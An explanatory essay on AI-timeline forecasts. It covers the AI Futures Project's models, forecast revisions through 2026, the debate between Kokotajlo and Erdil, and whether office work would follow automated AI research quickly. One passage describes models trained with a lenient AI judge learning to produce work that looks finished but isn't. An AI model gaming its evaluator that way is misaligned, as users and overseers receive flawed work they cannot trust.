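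In the median run of the model AI Futures Project published in December 2025, better taste alone was not enough for acceleration, though it was in 38% of simulations. Each doubling of AI's boost to research in the median run took 20% longer than the one before. In the older model behind the AI 2027 scenario, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four months and TED-AI were four doublings away, TED-AI would arrive after about 21 months in the newer model and 10 months in the older one. The newer model's actual forecasts are faster than this because it also includes growth in the number of chips.

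The most important setting is how quickly AI's research taste improves. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, used a value of 3.0, and Eli Lifland used 2.1. According to AI Futures Project, replacing only Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthened the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years. Lifland raised his value to 2.3 in August 2026 after seeing P-Zero's results.

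The model treats TED-AI as reached once AI exceeds the best human researchers by a certain margin, which the forecasters have to guess. It has no separate account of how AI learns other office work, such as payroll, law or graphic design. The short gap between SAR and TED-AI therefore depends on the assumption that whatever makes AI better at research also makes it better at other office work, fairly quickly. The group can't test that assumption with its data on research speed.

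The August update made very fast jumps less likely. The older version applied software improvements to the leading AI immediately, but in the new one the company must first train a model with them. Halstead also worried about unknown steps that must happen in sequence, and in a quarter of cases set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI. Halstead limited the longest forecasts because AI could eventually speed up chip production, which the model leaves out. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on parallel work could delay explosive progress after AI has automated R&D.

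### The record of these forecasts

The forecasters' dates have moved a lot, both earlier and later. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI would more likely than not be able to fully automate coding, an earlier milestone than a SAR.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

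The April 2025 dates are for the superhuman coder, which had to be far more productive than an Automated Coder. In December, the group moved its dates later even though the milestone had become easier, mainly because it had previously overestimated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By November, Lifland thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. That is more than two years before the date he had given in August for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

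In August the group took some comfort from the similar dates that three methods gave for an Automated Coder. Each method extrapolated a different measure: METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo thought the agreement was some reason for more confidence. But the group was still unprepared for November, because even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive, the speed-up of 1.7 that the group now infers had less than a 4% chance.

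After a surprise like that, a forecaster has to decide whether to doubt the model or the measurement. Suppose METR's method would produce a figure this high 60% of the time if AI's contribution really were 1.7 or more, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% would put the chance that the contribution was really that large at 20%. The group trusted METR's assessment much more than its own model. That was reasonable, because the group had always warned that many of the model's settings were guesses. But it then used the same model to calculate the February date, from runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability.

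Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the group's 2025 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted. With more data, the overall figure rose to about 75%, and by August the group put it at 70–90%.

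*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

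In August, AI's speed-up of software research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, the group judged that AI's speed-up of overall progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures aren't identical, but such a sudden reversal suggests that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. Mowshowitz thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, and worries that some have now gone too far. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028.

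### Patel, Christiano and Erdil

Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly happen as early as 2027. The sequence Patel describes implies a longer gap between AI research and other work than the AI Futures Project's does. Patel expects AI to become as generally capable as people within a year of a model that is very good at machine learning, perhaps GPT-7 or GPT-8. AI would then rapidly become better than people at everything.

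Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He defines superintelligence as AI much better than people at almost everything, a higher standard than TED-AI's, so his forecast is compatible with Lifland and colleagues' 35–65%. He expects automation to increase both the quality and the quantity of the labour in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

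Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that results in AI better than any human expert. In the debate itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo, the other participant, put the chance before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

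They disagree mainly about how much AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world. Erdil accepts that better AI would use these more efficiently. But a large explosion requires each gain in efficiency to lead to more, until the total gain is many factors of ten, enough for perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak. If Erdil is right, other work might still take a year or several years to follow a SAR, depending on how far behind AI was at that work and how fast it was improving.

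A short gap between AI research and other office work would not by itself show that Kokotajlo is right, because Erdil and Barnett's 2025 argument also implies one. They would expect both to come late. Gaps of decades now appear mainly in forecasts that include physical work, or in older surveys such as the one from 2016.

The two participants also made predictions for 2027, which can soon be checked. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that can do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed.

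### What would make other work follow quickly

People can learn a new job from a manual, some advice and a few weeks of practice, while current AI needs far more examples. In the debate, Kokotajlo predicted that weaknesses like this would "melt away" once automated research greatly sped up progress. Overcoming this weakness is the most important way the gap could be short, because one improvement in learning would help AI in every field.

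Suppose AI needs 20,000 scored examples to become an expert at settling a rare kind of insurance claim, but only 300 such claims exist. Building a bigger model may not help much. If AI researchers find a method that needs one-hundredth as many examples, the 300 existing claims are more than enough. The same method would help with tax disputes and school timetables, even if nobody at the AI company knew anything about either.

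A SAR would be well placed to look for such a method, because it could measure success inside a data centre. It could leave a subject out of a model's training data, then count how many examples the model needs to learn it. A solution may still be far off. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it plausible that AI would learn as efficiently as people within a few years, but he would not have been very surprised if AI had so far made only a small fraction of the progress needed.

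AI companies could also make up for slow learning with a lot of cheap labour. Suppose they wanted 200 simulated workplaces for each of 1,000 occupations, and each took a specialist 100 hours to build. That comes to 20 million hours, or about 10,000 years of full-time work. If AI did 95% of it, 2,000 specialists could do the remaining 500 years of work in three months, which a large AI company could afford.

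The remaining 5% might be the hardest part. AI agents can produce millions of plausible invoices, emails and spreadsheets, but someone has to be able to tell which are good. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, for example, rated poor freelance work far too highly. If companies trained models with a judge like that, the models would learn to produce work that looks finished even when it isn't.

Kokotajlo has suggested another way round the problem. Millions of copies of a model might work in different firms, and its developer could train the next version on what they all learned, so no single copy would need to learn quickly from its own mistakes. This would work best after firms had begun to use the agents widely and agreed to share their data, so it would help adequate agents become expert more than it would help agents get started.

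Christiano doesn't think AI needs all this experience before it becomes dangerous or highly competitive. In the interview with Patel, he argued that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it. Such an AI might be unable to run a particular firm's payroll on its first day but still learn to do it faster than any new employee. That is enough to meet the AI Futures Project's definition of TED-AI, which allows three months of preparation.

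### What would slow it down

Much of the knowledge in office jobs has never been written down. A claims handler knows which garages inflate their bills, and a payroll manager knows which director always submits expenses late. AI researchers can't work this out from public text, however clever they are. The group's model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, so Lifland expects data shortages to lengthen its timelines a bit. That forecast was about coding, and the shortage is probably more serious in fields that AI companies know little about.

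Slow feedback is another obstacle. An AI researcher can test a small change overnight, but a lender may have to wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Old records help because they contain both past decisions and their results, but they help less when AI proposes something nobody has tried.

Once other work is much faster, even a short wait for real-world results can make up most of the delay. In the earlier example, a tenfold speed-up cut a 20-month delay to two months. If five of the 20 months are spent waiting for such results, the delay shrinks only to six and a half months. If ten are, it shrinks only to 11. People who expect TED-AI two months after a SAR must therefore assume that AI needs almost nothing from outside the data centre.

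Physical work affects how soon AI can do nearly all work, but not the date of TED-AI. Robots have to be built, and factories take time to expand even if AI designs them. Lifland thinks general automation might still make a substantial difference within a year, since chips and robots would help produce more of both.

Law and custom mainly delay the use of AI, but they can also delay its ability by keeping training data from AI companies. Hospitals and law firms, for example, can't freely share patient records or client files. A company might train on artificial records instead, but only if it can check that they resemble real ones.

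### Steady progress in research, sudden progress elsewhere

A large gap between AI's ability in research and in other work might exist only because nobody has tried very hard to close it. Daniel Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate a single job, AI research. Until further effort on research brings smaller gains, he argues, other skills are worth training only if they bring in revenue or investors. After that, he says, companies will turn to everything else.

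On this view, AI researchers would see their work automated steadily, because companies are constantly trying to automate every part of it that AI might be able to do. A teacher or novelist would see little change for a while and then a great deal at once. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at work unrelated to AI research, because the companies' best staff are busy improving the skills that speed up research.

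Paleka thinks this differs from the period between 2019 and 2023, when companies trained models on huge amounts of general text and the models improved at almost everything without anyone planning it. Since then, improvement has depended more on carefully chosen data and simulated tasks, which companies have to prepare for each skill. Paleka accepts that gains from reinforcement learning may begin to carry over to more tasks that models weren't trained on, but doubts that they will be as broad as before.

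If Paleka is right, slow progress is better evidence that a task is hard for AI when companies have tried to improve AI at it. Rich companies have been working on getting AI to choose research questions, so if it stays bad at this, the problem is probably hard. If AI stays bad at transcribing music, perhaps nobody has bothered to train it. With real effort, other work would then catch up with programming sooner than the gaps that METR and others measured suggest.

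The argument is weaker for commercially valuable work. AI companies already pay to train models for specialised finance jobs, and the best models quickly overtook Mercor's junior accountants, so this work doesn't seem to be neglected. Robot control is harder for Paleka's argument to explain, because general language models recently became better at it than systems designed for robots. Companies may have trained for it deliberately. If they didn't, broad and unplanned improvement is still happening, and AI may keep getting better at other work alongside research rather than after it.

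The argument also combines two different situations. A model may have a skill that its training hasn't brought out, in which case a few weeks of further training could produce a sudden improvement. If it lacks the skill, the company has to find data and wait for feedback. Researchers could tell these apart now by giving a public model a modest amount of training in a neglected job, such as planning lessons. A large improvement that carried over to new lessons and satisfied experienced teachers would support Paleka's view. If the model improved only as fast as people could supply new examples, a sudden catch-up would be less likely.

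The timing of later progress would be a stronger test. If Paleka is right, AI will improve slowly at many unrelated kinds of neglected work while it takes over research, and then improve quickly at most of them within the same few months. AI companies would also spend mostly on research skills at first, and then sharply increase spending on training for other jobs. Outsiders would need to know when companies developed their internal models, because the public would see the same sudden jump if a company had improved its AI steadily and then released two years of progress at once.
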